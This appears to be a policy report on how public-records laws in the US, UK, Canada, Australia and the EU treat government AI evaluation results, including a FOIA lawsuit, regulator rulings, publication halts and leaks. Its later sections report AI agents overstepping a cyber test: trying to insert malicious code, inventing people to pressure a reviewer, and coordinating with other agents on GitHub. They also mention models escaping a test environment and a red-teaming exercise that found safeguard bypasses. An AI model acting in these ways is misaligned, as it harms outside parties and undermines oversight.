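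Exemptions that don't depend on harm hold up better. Canada's section 13 still applies after a leak or a release by another Canadian department, according to the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada. Australia's section 33(b) also still applies. Neither makes the released report secret again, but both can still protect material that has not come out, such as passages that the first country deleted.

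### Consultation, consent and veto

A promise to respect the sender's wishes can mean consultation, a consent rule or a veto. Consultation lets the sender argue against release. A consent rule blocks release until the sender agrees, so the document stays secret if the sender doesn't reply. A veto lets the sender stop release by objecting, but it is of little use if nobody tells the sender about the request.

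Most of these laws provide for consulting the foreign government that sent the information but don't require its consent. An Australian agency can extend its normal 30-day deadline by 30 days to consult a foreign government, but the agency makes the final decision. The EU requires the foreign sender's consent to release certain classified documents. Canada goes further, allowing the release of any information received in confidence from a foreign government only if that government consents or makes the information public.

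Even in Canada, officials can sometimes release information from a foreign government after that government refuses consent. The records in the Barnes case included a 12-page foreign report, at least part of which the foreign government had already released under its own access law. Canadian officials asked for consent to release the whole report, and the foreign government refused. The Federal Court of Canada held that the officials still had discretion to release the part already made public, and had acted unreasonably by failing to consider doing so.

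The sender might never hear about a request. A Canadian foreign ministry official testified in the Barnes case that the government does not automatically consult the sender. Officials consider, among other things, whether the other country is likely to respond and whether asking could damage relations. An appeal court had ruled in 2000, on a parallel privacy provision, that officials must make reasonable efforts to seek consent.

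Whoever runs a test can lose control over the release of its results once they are forwarded. If CAISI sends a report to AISI and AISI forwards it to Ottawa, the government "from which the information was obtained" under section 13 is, read literally, Britain's. Britain could then consent to the release of an American report, and publication by the United States might not meet the section's condition for release. A Canadian court could well read the section more sensibly, but CAISI would be safer agreeing terms for forwarding before it sends anything.

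An agreement between institutes may protect information less than its confidentiality clause suggests. Under the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), each side is expected to keep the other's information confidential, subject to its own laws. A recipient that intends to disclose information "will seek to provide reasonable notice", but the memorandum doesn't require it to obtain consent. The memorandum is not legally binding and doesn't authorise the exchange of classified information.

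The memorandum is still useful because it helps prove that the countries exchanged a report in confidence, which both section 13 and section 33(b) require. But it doesn't treat information that the recipient develops independently as confidential. If Australia receives a Canadian report and then runs its own test of the same model, its new scores may fall outside the memorandum even if they are almost identical to Canada's.

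### Which protection matters most

When a country holds a report from a partner, the public interest test seems to matter most. Mandatory protection stops officials from choosing to release the report, but few will want to, since the partner might then stop sharing. The greater danger is that a tribunal or court will overrule, on public interest grounds, officials who are trying to keep the report secret.

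Britain and Australia both protect foreign confidences without proof of harm, and both let officials release them. In Britain, a tribunal can accept that CAISI's report is confidential and still order its release because the public needs to know about a dangerous model. But in Australia, a reviewer who accepts that section 33(b) applies does not weigh the public interest in release.

The United States doesn't fit this pattern. Its exemptions have no public interest test, but an unclassified British report might not qualify for any of them because FOIA has no general equivalent of section 13 or section 33(b). The lack of such an exemption is a bigger problem than whether protection is mandatory.

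Who tested the model mainly affects how well the tester's own copy of the results is protected. If the Canadian institute tests a model and sends its report to Australia, the Australian government can protect its copy as a foreign confidence. Canada can't do that for the original, and section 20 probably prevents it from claiming commercial confidentiality for the results. A requester who knows which institute ran the test may therefore have a better chance of getting the report from that institute than from any country that received it.

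## What happened when people requested AI testing records

Agencies don't always apply exemptions the way a court eventually would, so this section looks at how they have answered real requests. The main American case is a lawsuit over the White House's rules for reviewing AI models before release. In Britain, the Information Commissioner has ruled on several requests about AI tools that public bodies tried out or planned to use themselves. No requester in these cases asked for a confidential evaluation of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time), so the fact that no government was forced to release one doesn't show that the exemptions would have protected it.

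Two requests to departments that ran testing institutes produced only administrative papers, and neither department had to decide whether to release a test score. In Britain, DSIT released some information about AISI's San Francisco conference (request FOI2024-00412). Australia's industry department released briefings about its new institute.

### The lawsuit over the White House's review rules

The lawsuit concerns the framework for reviewing models before release and the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, both voluntary programmes that President Trump's June 2026 executive order called for. The White House launched the clearinghouse on July 14 as GOLD EAGLE. On August 3, an unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework was finished but that the White House would not publish it. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the official as saying that just because things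 are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Four days later Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works to stop the United States from becoming more authoritarian, sent FOIA requests to four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. ONCD coordinates cyber policy in the White House. The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls, and in June it had used them in a directive that led Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to two models within ninety minutes.

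Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) lists six kinds of record, none of which is a test result. Three cover the framework's full text, its legal basis, and the companies that joined it or that officials considered for it. The other three cover GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation, its legal basis, and the companies that joined it or that officials considered for it. Protect Democracy did not send a request to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. It told the court that it wanted no classified information and that its requests did not cover the secret benchmarks and thresholds.

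Protect Democracy asked for expedited processing, a request that agencies must decide on within ten calendar days. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), only ONCD responded substantively in that time. It said it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources for searching and reviewing the records. Protect Democracy treated this as a refusal to expedite and appealed. The Treasury and the export-control bureau did not acknowledge the requests within the ten days. The science office asked Protect Democracy to submit its request another way, which restarted the response period on August 25.

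Protect Democracy sued on September 1 in the federal trial court in Washington (case 26-3064). None of the agencies had yet reached the ordinary deadline of 20 working days, but a requester can sue over expedited processing alone. Protect Democracy asked the judge to order the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and either produce the records or justify withholding them by September 30.

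Protect Democracy argued for speed because the records would soon be out of date. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, and each release may go through the review. Congress also had to decide by September 30 whether to extend the 2015 cyber information-sharing act, which GOLD EAGLE relies on. The memorandum cites earlier cases in which courts accepted similar arguments and ordered faster release of census records before the count closed, and of papers on warrantless wiretapping in time for congressional hearings. The group's case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), includes supporting declarations. One is from State Senator Josh Becker of California, where lawmakers were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal framework.

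On September 15 the two sides filed a joint status report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request. It dropped the lists of participating companies and kept four categories: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, documents identifying the framework's "trusted partners" (organisations that get access to a model before its general release), and records of the legal authority for both programmes.

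### The October reply

The government answered on October 30, twelve weeks after the original request. It found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them in full. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it withheld them despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

The letter came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the exemption claimed for it, so that a requester can challenge the claim without seeing the record. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes three groups of records in the index:

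- The framework itself, a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated July 31, 2026. The government claimed Exemptions 1, 3 and 5.
- A draft executive order about AI security from May 24, which is also seven pages long. The government cited this as the record of its legal authority and claimed Exemption 5.
- 28 messages totalling 46 pages, dated from June 25 to September 17, 2026, which told AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before release. All but one were emails. The government claimed Exemptions 1, 3 and 4.

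The index lists nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Either no such document exists or the agencies didn't find it, and Protect Democracy could challenge the search over this omission. The government also said it could not release any part of the 60 pages separately. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed.

### How strong the government's claims look

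The classification claim is hard to reconcile with what the White House official told Axios. The official may have been mistaken, or someone may have classified the framework after the request arrived, which the rules allow. According to the complaint, the government had also shared the framework with selected AI companies. The government would have to explain how their staff came to read a document that it said in its letter could cause "grave damage to national security" if disclosed. A judge who defers to that prediction can still ask whether officials followed the classification rules.

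The government relies on the 2015 information-sharing act for its Exemption 3 claim, although a set of rules for reviewing models isn't obviously a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure. If a court accepted the claim, the act could protect much more of an evaluation file than just a developer's reports of security flaws.

The government wrote the messages to AI companies itself, so it had to explain why Exemption 4 would cover them. It said the names of the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to ONCD. A customer list is plainly more commercial than the contractors' names in the D.C. Circuit's 2023 case. But Protect Democracy could answer that the messages also record the government's own decisions about which customers to approve. The Second Circuit used similar reasoning when it ordered the Federal Reserve to release its records of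 emergency loans, though that ruling doesn't bind a court in Washington.

Exemption 5 probably covers the draft order, which dates from nine days before the president signed the final one. It fits the framework less well, because the protection for internal deliberation normally ends once officials adopt a document as policy, and the White House had announced that the framework was complete. But the government's letter also cites the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents.

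Even a complete win for Protect Democracy would not settle how a court would treat a partner government's test scores. If AISI had sent a report to CAISI, the judge would have to decide whether it was commercial information and whose harm counted. This case concerns a set of White House rules, which raise neither question. It is better evidence of how agencies behave. Four agencies together refused to release a single line, even though the requester had said it did not want classified material. CAISI might release more, since NIST publishes a good deal of its work, but it would probably refuse a request for AISI's report at first.

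Protect Democracy's request has so far revealed less about the framework than journalists' sources did. On August 4, three days before the group sent the request, Axios reported that the framework excluded open-source models, kept models in a high-security environment during a 30-day review, and logged access to them.

### British requests about AI trials

The closest recent British case concerns government tests of AI, though not of frontier models. Someone asked the Home Office for information about its evaluation of pilot tests of AI tools for processing asylum applications, and the department refused. The Information Commissioner ruled in the department's favour on 8 June 2026 (case IC-451440-Z4C5; ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

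The Commissioner accepted two exemptions, one of which was section 41, for information received in confidence. Section 41 covers only information that an authority obtained from someone else, so the Commissioner must have accepted that at least some of the material came from outside the department, perhaps from a supplier. The decision leaves in place the usual rule that section 41 doesn't protect what a department learns from its own testing.

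The other exemption was section 35(1)(a), which covers information relating to the formulation or development of government policy. The department doesn't have to prove harm, but the public interest test applies. Because the exemption applies regardless of who wrote the information, it could protect the Home Office's own findings as well as a supplier's.

AISI could also try to use section 35 if its results fed into a decision such as whether to regulate a type of model. But a routine AISI score for a commercial model may not relate to any particular policy, whereas the Home Office was testing tools for its own asylum system. Under the UK Act, once the government has taken a policy decision, statistical information used as background to it also no longer counts as relating to policy formulation, and a requester could argue that test scores are statistics.

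The Home Office had successfully relied on the same exemption six months earlier, in case IC-372104-F5H9. A requester had asked the department for the Strategic Facial Matching project's data protection impact assessments, which examine the privacy risks of a planned use of personal data. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025) records that the Commissioner found the public interest favoured withholding them.

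An older case is closer to an AI developer's position. A requester asked a London council for the evaluation report on its trial of AnyVision's facial recognition software, and for its agreement with the company. According to *London Borough of Waltham Forest (Local Government)* (2021), the council claimed sections 41 and 43(2). The Commissioner upheld the refusal under section 43(2), for commercial harm, and found that the public interest favoured secrecy. A request to the Cabinet Office for a developer's testing agreement and AISI's report would be quite similar, and the developer could cite the decision as an example of an evaluation report withheld for commercial reasons. However, the Commissioner's decisions don't bind the tribunal, and the public has a stronger reason to want the results for a frontier model with millions of users.

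Other requesters have obtained some information. In September 2025 the Commissioner ordered the Department for Work and Pensions to disclose its list of AI tools intended for a public register of government algorithms, except those already published (case IC-373952-J4Z8). The list contained no test results. The department had refused the request under section 22, which covers information that an authority intends to publish later, but the ICO (2025) decided that the exemption didn't apply.

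A request under Scotland's own freedom-of-information law did produce an evaluation. In its response, *AI performance evaluation and system impact*, Social Security Scotland released a proof-of-concept report on an AI system that helps its client advisers find information. The agency withheld some personal data and said it didn't hold some of the other information requested. A test of an agency's internal assistant is much less sensitive than a test of whether an unreleased model can write cyberattacks, so the release is little evidence about item B, but it shows that a public body will sometimes hand over an AI evaluation without a regulator's order.

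The Commissioner's decisions probably make British authorities look more secretive than they are. A case reaches the Commissioner only when a requester complains, and people who got what they asked for rarely have reason to.

### Requests to the European Commission

The AI Office is part of the Commission's digital department. The European Commission's *Application in 2025 of Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2026) puts that department's share at 5.6 percent of the 6,434 initial applications the Commission received in 2025, or about 360. Many would have concerned the department's other work, such as telecoms and online platforms, and the Commission's figures don't show how many concerned the AI Office. These applicants couldn't have asked for evaluations made under the office's enforcement powers, because it didn't gain them until after 2025.

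Across the whole Commission, officials gave applicants full access to 28.5 percent of the documents they requested, gave partial access to 48.7 percent and refused access to the remaining 22.8 percent. Personal data protection made up more than half of the exceptions they applied, and commercial interests made up 13.9 percent. The exceptions that matter most for items D and E were public security, at 6.1 percent, and international relations, at 5.6 percent.

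Asking for a review often helps. In 2025 the Commission gave full access in 19.5 percent of reviews and partial access in 46.3 percent. It confirmed its initial reply, with no further access, in 34.3 percent. Applicants seem to be using this right more often, since requests for review nearly doubled from 355 in 2021 to 697 in 2025, while initial applications fell.

Commercial interests accounted for only 8.9 percent of the exceptions applied on review. The share for inspections, investigations and audits rose from 8.0 percent at the initial stage to 21.5 percent on review. The two stages don't cover the same documents, so this doesn't prove that commercial claims fail more often. But the rise fits the case law on mergers and cartels, which lets the Commission presume that investigation files are confidential.

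The European Ombudsman closed 104 complaints about access to Commission documents in 2025 and found maladministration in eight. In one of those cases (1746/2024), it objected to the Commission's use of a general presumption of non-disclosure. A requester could cite that finding, though it isn't binding, if the AI Office refused to examine an evaluation file document by document.

Applicants who went to court did better. The General Court gave six judgments on access to Commission documents in 2025, and in five of them it annulled the Commission's decision wholly or in part. The New York Times and one of its journalists won one of these cases in May 2025, having sued in 2023 over the newspaper's request for text messages between the Commission's president and the head of Pfizer. Six judgments are too few to predict the next one, and the people who sue are presumably those with the best arguments.

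### How often US agencies refuse, and how long they take

Complete refusals are uncommon in the United States. In the 2025 fiscal year, federal agencies decided 824,767 requests by applying FOIA's exemptions. They released everything in 18.9 percent, part in 74.8 percent and nothing in 6.3 percent, according to the US Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). By that standard, the reply to Protect Democracy was unusually restrictive.

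These averages are a poor guide to requests about AI testing, though. The Department of Homeland Security received 60 percent of all requests, many of them from people who wanted immigration records, so privacy exemptions made up about 61 percent of all exemptions agencies cited. Exemption 4 (commercial confidentiality) made up 0.68 percent and Exemption 1 (classification) 0.21 percent. Those figures reflect what people usually ask for, and they don't show how often agencies succeed when they claim either exemption.

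The figures on delay are more useful, because every requester has to join a queue. At the end of the fiscal year, 339,671 requests had passed their legal deadline, 27 percent more than a year earlier. Over the same period, full-time FOIA staff at 25 large departments and agencies fell by 16 percent, according to *Appendix B (The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report)* (2026) from OGIS, the federal office that mediates FOIA disputes. The Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) reported a backlog of 144 requests for the spring quarter of 2026, shortly before Protect Democracy's request arrived. That backlog makes the office's complaint about limited resources more believable.

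The Commerce Department, which would handle a request for CAISI's records, answers simple requests in 20 to 30 days on average, compared with about 49 days across the government. But a request for an evaluation file would almost certainly count as complex, because officials would have to review transcripts and consult the developer and perhaps a foreign government. Across all agencies, a quarter of complex requests took more than 100 days. Appeals within agencies took another 94 days on average.

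Adam Marshall, a lawyer who has litigated FOIA requests for news organisations for more than a decade, writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* that many reporters now use FOIA only for projects with deadlines as long as a book's. That could mean fewer requests for AI evaluations. A competitor or an advocacy group with its own lawyers can more easily wait, or sue as Protect Democracy did.

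Delay can protect a shared result even where no exemption applies. Suppose CAISI took 100 days to refuse a request for AISI's report and the Commerce Department took another 94 to reverse the refusal on appeal. The requester would wait more than six months to read any of it. By then the developer would probably have fixed the weaknesses in item D and might have replaced the model. Reusable test questions and participants' names stay sensitive for much longer, so the sender can't rely on delay to protect them.

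## Disclosure by other routes: official publication, legislatures, courts and leaks

Government testers have voluntarily published far more than requesters have obtained from them. Legislators have pressed for access, but in recent cases they asked for explanations and meetings rather than files. One well-documented leak revealed one figure, some company names and a few examples. Leaks are the hardest route to rank because a private leak to a competitor may never be discovered.

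Exemptions don't prevent disclosure by any of these routes. An exemption lets a public body refuse to give a document to a requester, but officials can still publish it, a court can order them to produce it, and an employee can describe it to a reporter. Any ban on disclosure would have to come from another law or a contract.

### What CAISI has published

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST, but it seems to have published few of them. At least five CAISI evaluations are public: DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, and GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. The last two came out after NIST gave its total. That total may also include two joint tests with the British institute, of Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which CAISI's predecessor published in late 2024.

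All five reports issued under CAISI's name are about Chinese models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models from a public website and tested them on its own servers, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Such a test needs no agreement with the developer, so there is no item A in the file and no promise of secrecy to break. The reports are therefore poor evidence of how CAISI would treat its findings on an unreleased American model.

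Results for American models do appear in these assessments as comparisons, however. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, a test of attack writing, and 24 percent on the same test in the later Kimi K3 assessment. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2 percent. CAISI ran the American models with some safeguards switched off, a setup the public can't use, and Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected organisations. Anyone can now read a government-generated score for a restricted American model without a legal dispute over disclosure.

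Officials who publish voluntarily can also write the document for the public. The GLM-5.2 report describes a private set of 30 malicious cyber requests and another of sensitive biology questions, but leaves out the questions themselves. If someone requested the same evaluation under FOIA, CAISI would have to start from its existing records, including the logs, and justify each deletion.

### The June 2026 halt

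The same discretion lets officials stop publishing. CAISI was told to pause publication while agencies implemented the new executive order, according to a June 9 Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo. Officials were increasingly worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models internally. In a June 26 letter, Senator Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

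The halt wasn't complete. The GLM-5.2 report is dated July 8 but cites a company valuation from July 17, so it must have come out more than a month after the Journal's story. The joint Kimi K3 assessment followed on July 23. The administration hasn't explained either release. Both reports found a Chinese model well behind the best American ones at cyberattacks, a convenient result for an administration that wants to show an American lead.

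CAISI's published reports also cover less than they used to. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to the Commerce Secretary in August that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the president's AI Action Plan directs it to study both and publish as appropriate. NIST listed censorship among the risks when it announced the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, but the GLM-5.2 report has no section on it. Someone can request the results under FOIA if CAISI ran those tests and didn't publish them. However, FOIA doesn't make an agency create records, so a request will produce nothing if CAISI no longer runs the tests.

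By November the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The center had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials told the reporter that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the findings.

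The Commerce Department had already removed a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Neither taking down a web page nor changing a reporting line affects a FOIA request for the agreements, as long as the department still holds the records.

### AISI's August statement

AISI has been more willing to publish findings about American companies. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes what it found after its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July 2026. During a routine cyber test, AI agents had gone beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a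 public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer reviewing it. The reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI named both developers and released a longer technical report alongside the statement. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) covered the findings on 5 August, eight days after AISI discovered the problem. Someone filing a freedom-of-information request would probably not have received even an acknowledgement in that time.

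The developers presumably disliked this, since both were selling agents to businesses. AISI softened the statement by stressing that it had given the agents open internet access and switched off the companies' misuse filters, which isn't how customers use the models. It also took some of the blame, acknowledging that some of its instructions had wrongly led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds, and that nobody had set up live monitoring of the test.

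If a journalist had asked the Cabinet Office for the same findings, officials could have considered the exemptions for commercial harm, crime prevention and national security. AISI didn't need to consider any of them to publish. Its duty of confidence to the developers would restrict what it could reveal of their material, but probably not its account of what the agents did to strangers on the internet. AISI contacted affected people before publishing and didn't name the reviewer in its statement, so it dealt with the item C problem without legal argument.

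A tester's findings can also come out through the developer. AI companies usually publish a "system card" with a new model, describing its abilities and the tests it went through. Transformer reports that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list vulnerabilities that AISI found but none from CAISI. The company decides what goes in the card, so the disclosure is selective, but neither the company nor a government can easily claim that a published finding is confidential.

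### Legislatures

FOIA's exemptions limit what the public can obtain, but under 5 U.S.C. 552(d) the act "is not authority to withhold information from Congress". If a committee demands CAISI's report on an unreleased model, the Commerce Department can't refuse by citing Exemption 4. It would need another ground, such as executive privilege, and such disputes usually end in a negotiated compromise.

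The Justice Department has long read section 552(d) as covering the two houses of Congress and their committees, normally acting through a chair, but not individual members. On that reading, Khanna, who leads his committee's minority, has no more right to a CAISI file than the journalist in London. He asked the department for explanations and Budd asked it to publish, but neither requested a specific evaluation.

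Giving a document to Congress doesn't by itself make it public. In *Murphy v. Department of the Army* (1979), the D.C. Circuit held that the Army could still withhold a memorandum from the public after showing it to a congressman. But a committee can decide to publish what it receives, and the Constitution protects members from being prosecuted or sued over what they do in legislative proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. If a committee obtained AISI's report from CAISI, Britain could object through diplomatic channels but could not block publication.

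Legislators can also ask a developer for information directly, which no one can do under FOIA. In August 2026 the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing, according to MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026). They acted on reports that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment during one of the company's own evaluations and broken into other organisations' systems.

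In Britain, select committees have the power to send for "persons, papers and records", but they can't force a government department to comply. That requires an order from the House of Commons itself, which a government with a secure majority can usually prevent.

Even arranging a meeting can be slow. Byrne (2026), who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote to AISI's director on 7 September to complain that AISI had taken until that week to confirm a meeting requested in July, and had then offered a date during the party-conference recess, when the committee's members would be away. Byrne asked for a reply by 15 September and copied in the minister. The committee wanted the meeting to complete its inquiry, so the letter is evidence that it put pressure on AISI but does not show that AISI disclosed anything.

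### Courts

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, including confidential ones, through a process called discovery. If an AI developer's model broke into a company's network and the company sued, it could demand every government evaluation in the developer's files. The judge would consider whether the documents were relevant and the burden of producing them proportionate, rather than apply public-records law.

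The company could also subpoena CAISI, though federal agencies have their own procedures for resisting subpoenas in cases where they aren't a party. A FOIA exemption would not be enough to block the subpoena, because the D.C. Circuit held in *Friedman v. Bache Halsey Stuart Shields* (1984) that information exempt under FOIA isn't automatically privileged in a lawsuit. CAISI would need a recognised privilege, such as those for state secrets or officials' deliberations. No general privilege protects commercial secrets, so item A may be easier to get in court than through a FOIA request.

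Courts make up for this by controlling who reads the documents. Under Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue a protective order restricting how the parties use trade secrets and other confidential commercial information. Orders in technology cases often let only outside lawyers and approved experts see the most sensitive files, and require them to return or destroy their copies afterwards. A developer might prefer this to a FOIA release, which gives the document to its rivals as well as the requester.

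The protection gets weaker as a case approaches trial. The public has a presumptive right to see court records, so a judge needs good reasons to seal an evaluation that one side has used as evidence. Protection weakens similarly in English courts, where a party may use the other side's documents only for the case itself until someone reads them out or refers to them at a public hearing.

A protective order may also have little effect in another country. In 2018 a House of Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. The founder of a small company that was suing Facebook had copies with him on a visit to London, and the committee ordered him to hand them over. It then published about 250 pages. An evaluation file sealed by a California court could become public in the same way, although a committee would need a strong reason to take such a confrontational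 step.

### Leaks and breaches

The best-documented leak of a government evaluation concerns a red-teaming exercise, in which people try to make AI systems misbehave. NIST ran the exercise with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024. About 40 researchers spent two days attacking systems that several companies had volunteered. They found 139 new ways around the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on a WIRED story.

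The organisers wrote a report, but NIST never released it. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. A participant confirmed in a short blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the report was never published. The participant noted that the date was January 2025 and left readers to draw their own conclusions.

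The leak revealed which systems the researchers had attacked, and that Meta's Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when they asked in languages such as Russian or Gujarati. It did not reveal the list of 139 methods. In the terms of the specimen file, it exposed a summary of item B and a little of item D. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), co-written by some of the organisers, later described the exercise without listing the findings. It referred to NIST only as "an undisclosed U.S. government partner" in the conference exercise, two months after the press had named the agency.

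Most other leaks about government testing have concerned how it is run. Unnamed sources told reporters about the instruction to stop publishing, the outline of the White House's review framework and the request that developers withhold new models from AISI. Most reporters are less interested in a score or a transcript than in a dispute inside the White House, and fewer people have access to scores or transcripts.

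Under *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990), a US agency loses the right to withhold specific information once it has officially disclosed that information, but a leak printed in a newspaper doesn't have that effect. NIST could therefore still claim an exemption for the red-teaming report, if one applies.

Section 3 of Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it an offence for a civil servant to make a damaging disclosure of confidential information obtained from another state, and the information's confidentiality can be enough to establish the damage. An AISI employee who gave CAISI's report to a newspaper could be prosecuted even if a tribunal would have ordered the Cabinet Office to release the same pages.

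AI agents can also reveal details of a test. During AISI's July incident, one agent posted public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GitHub helped AISI remove what the agent left behind. AISI didn't report losing any results this way, but while the messages were up, anyone could have read notes about a government evaluation that no official had decided to release.

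## How developers and governments respond to the risk

A public-records law can affect sharing even if no court ever orders a release, because developers that fear one may refuse to let governments pass on their evaluation results. American trade bodies have shown this fear by asking for protection from FOIA, but they wrote far more about paperwork and hackers. In autumn 2026 the US and UK governments publicly disagreed over access to new models, and none of the reported reasons concerned records law.

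### What trade bodies asked for

The clearest requests for protection date from autumn 2024, when the US government planned to make test reports compulsory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced a draft rule that would require developers of the most powerful models to report on their development work, cybersecurity and red-teaming results. These reports would have resembled item A of the specimen file, since companies would have been describing their own tests.

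The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, replied that the reports would contain highly sensitive information. It asked the government to keep them confidential and secure, and to exempt them from FOIA requests. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), which represents nearly 400 companies, made a milder request on the same day, asking the bureau to clarify how it would protect the information, "including whether it will be exempting it from FOIA requests".

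FOIA takes up one sentence of the Chamber's letter and half a sentence of SIIA's. Both groups wrote more about the reporting workload. The bureau had estimated that up to 15 companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on quarterly reports, or about 333 hours per company. They thought this estimate was too low and asked for fewer reports.

SIIA also worried more about intruders than about FOIA requesters. It pointed to recent breaches of government-held information and asked for isolated storage with careful access controls. It warned against emailing an encrypted file and then emailing the password separately, since anyone who broke into the inbox would get both. Encryption doesn't prevent a FOIA release, because the agency can decrypt its own files. SIIA asked the bureau to collect only what it needed for national defence, which would reduce the risk of both theft and FOIA release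 by limiting what the government holds.

Neither body objected to sharing reports with partner governments, but the draft rule wasn't about international sharing, so they had little reason to raise it. SIIA mentioned the Network only when it asked for American reporting rules to be compatible with foreign ones, so that companies wouldn't have to duplicate work.

The rule never took effect, because President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, which GovTech says experts had expected. The letters are still useful evidence, but not strong evidence about individual developers. Trade bodies write for many members, and a developer worried about FOIA can raise it privately while negotiating a testing agreement. The law also already provided part of what the trade bodies wanted, because the bureau would have collected the reports under the Defense Production Act, which has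 its own secrecy clause. That clause doesn't cover models that developers now hand over voluntarily, so these developers have more reason to worry than the trade bodies had in 2024.

Experience with infrastructure security suggests that an exemption alone doesn't produce much sharing. After the September 2001 attacks, companies told Congress that FOIA deterred them from reporting weaknesses in power grids, pipelines and other infrastructure. Congress exempted such reports in 2002. Four years later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the scheme had received only a few hundred submissions. Companies were still unsure what information the government wanted, how officials would use it and whether they would protect it. Exempting AI test results would remove one objection to sharing them, but developers would still need a reason to share.

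### The dispute over British testing

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved organisations on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, AISI had never before missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that only a set of US organisations could use the model. Anthropic added that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. When ITPro published its story, Anthropic had not explained why it left AISI out.

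One possible motive does involve disclosure. Four weeks earlier, AISI had published its incident report, which attributed most of the unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5, and a company might well hesitate to give AISI its next model after that. But AISI chose to publish the report, so a stronger exemption in the UK Act would have made no difference. OpenAI, whose model took the remaining unsanctioned actions, still let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it in the same week as Mythos 5.1.

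On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) reports that a senior official explained the request by saying that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before it let partners have the models, that the companies were American, and that the government had followed the same policy with every new frontier model. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the story appeared, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

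The order of events isn't clear. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, treats Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 as a response to the White House, although the model came out more than three weeks before Politico's story. The White House may have made its request well before reporters heard about it, or Anthropic may have acted first.

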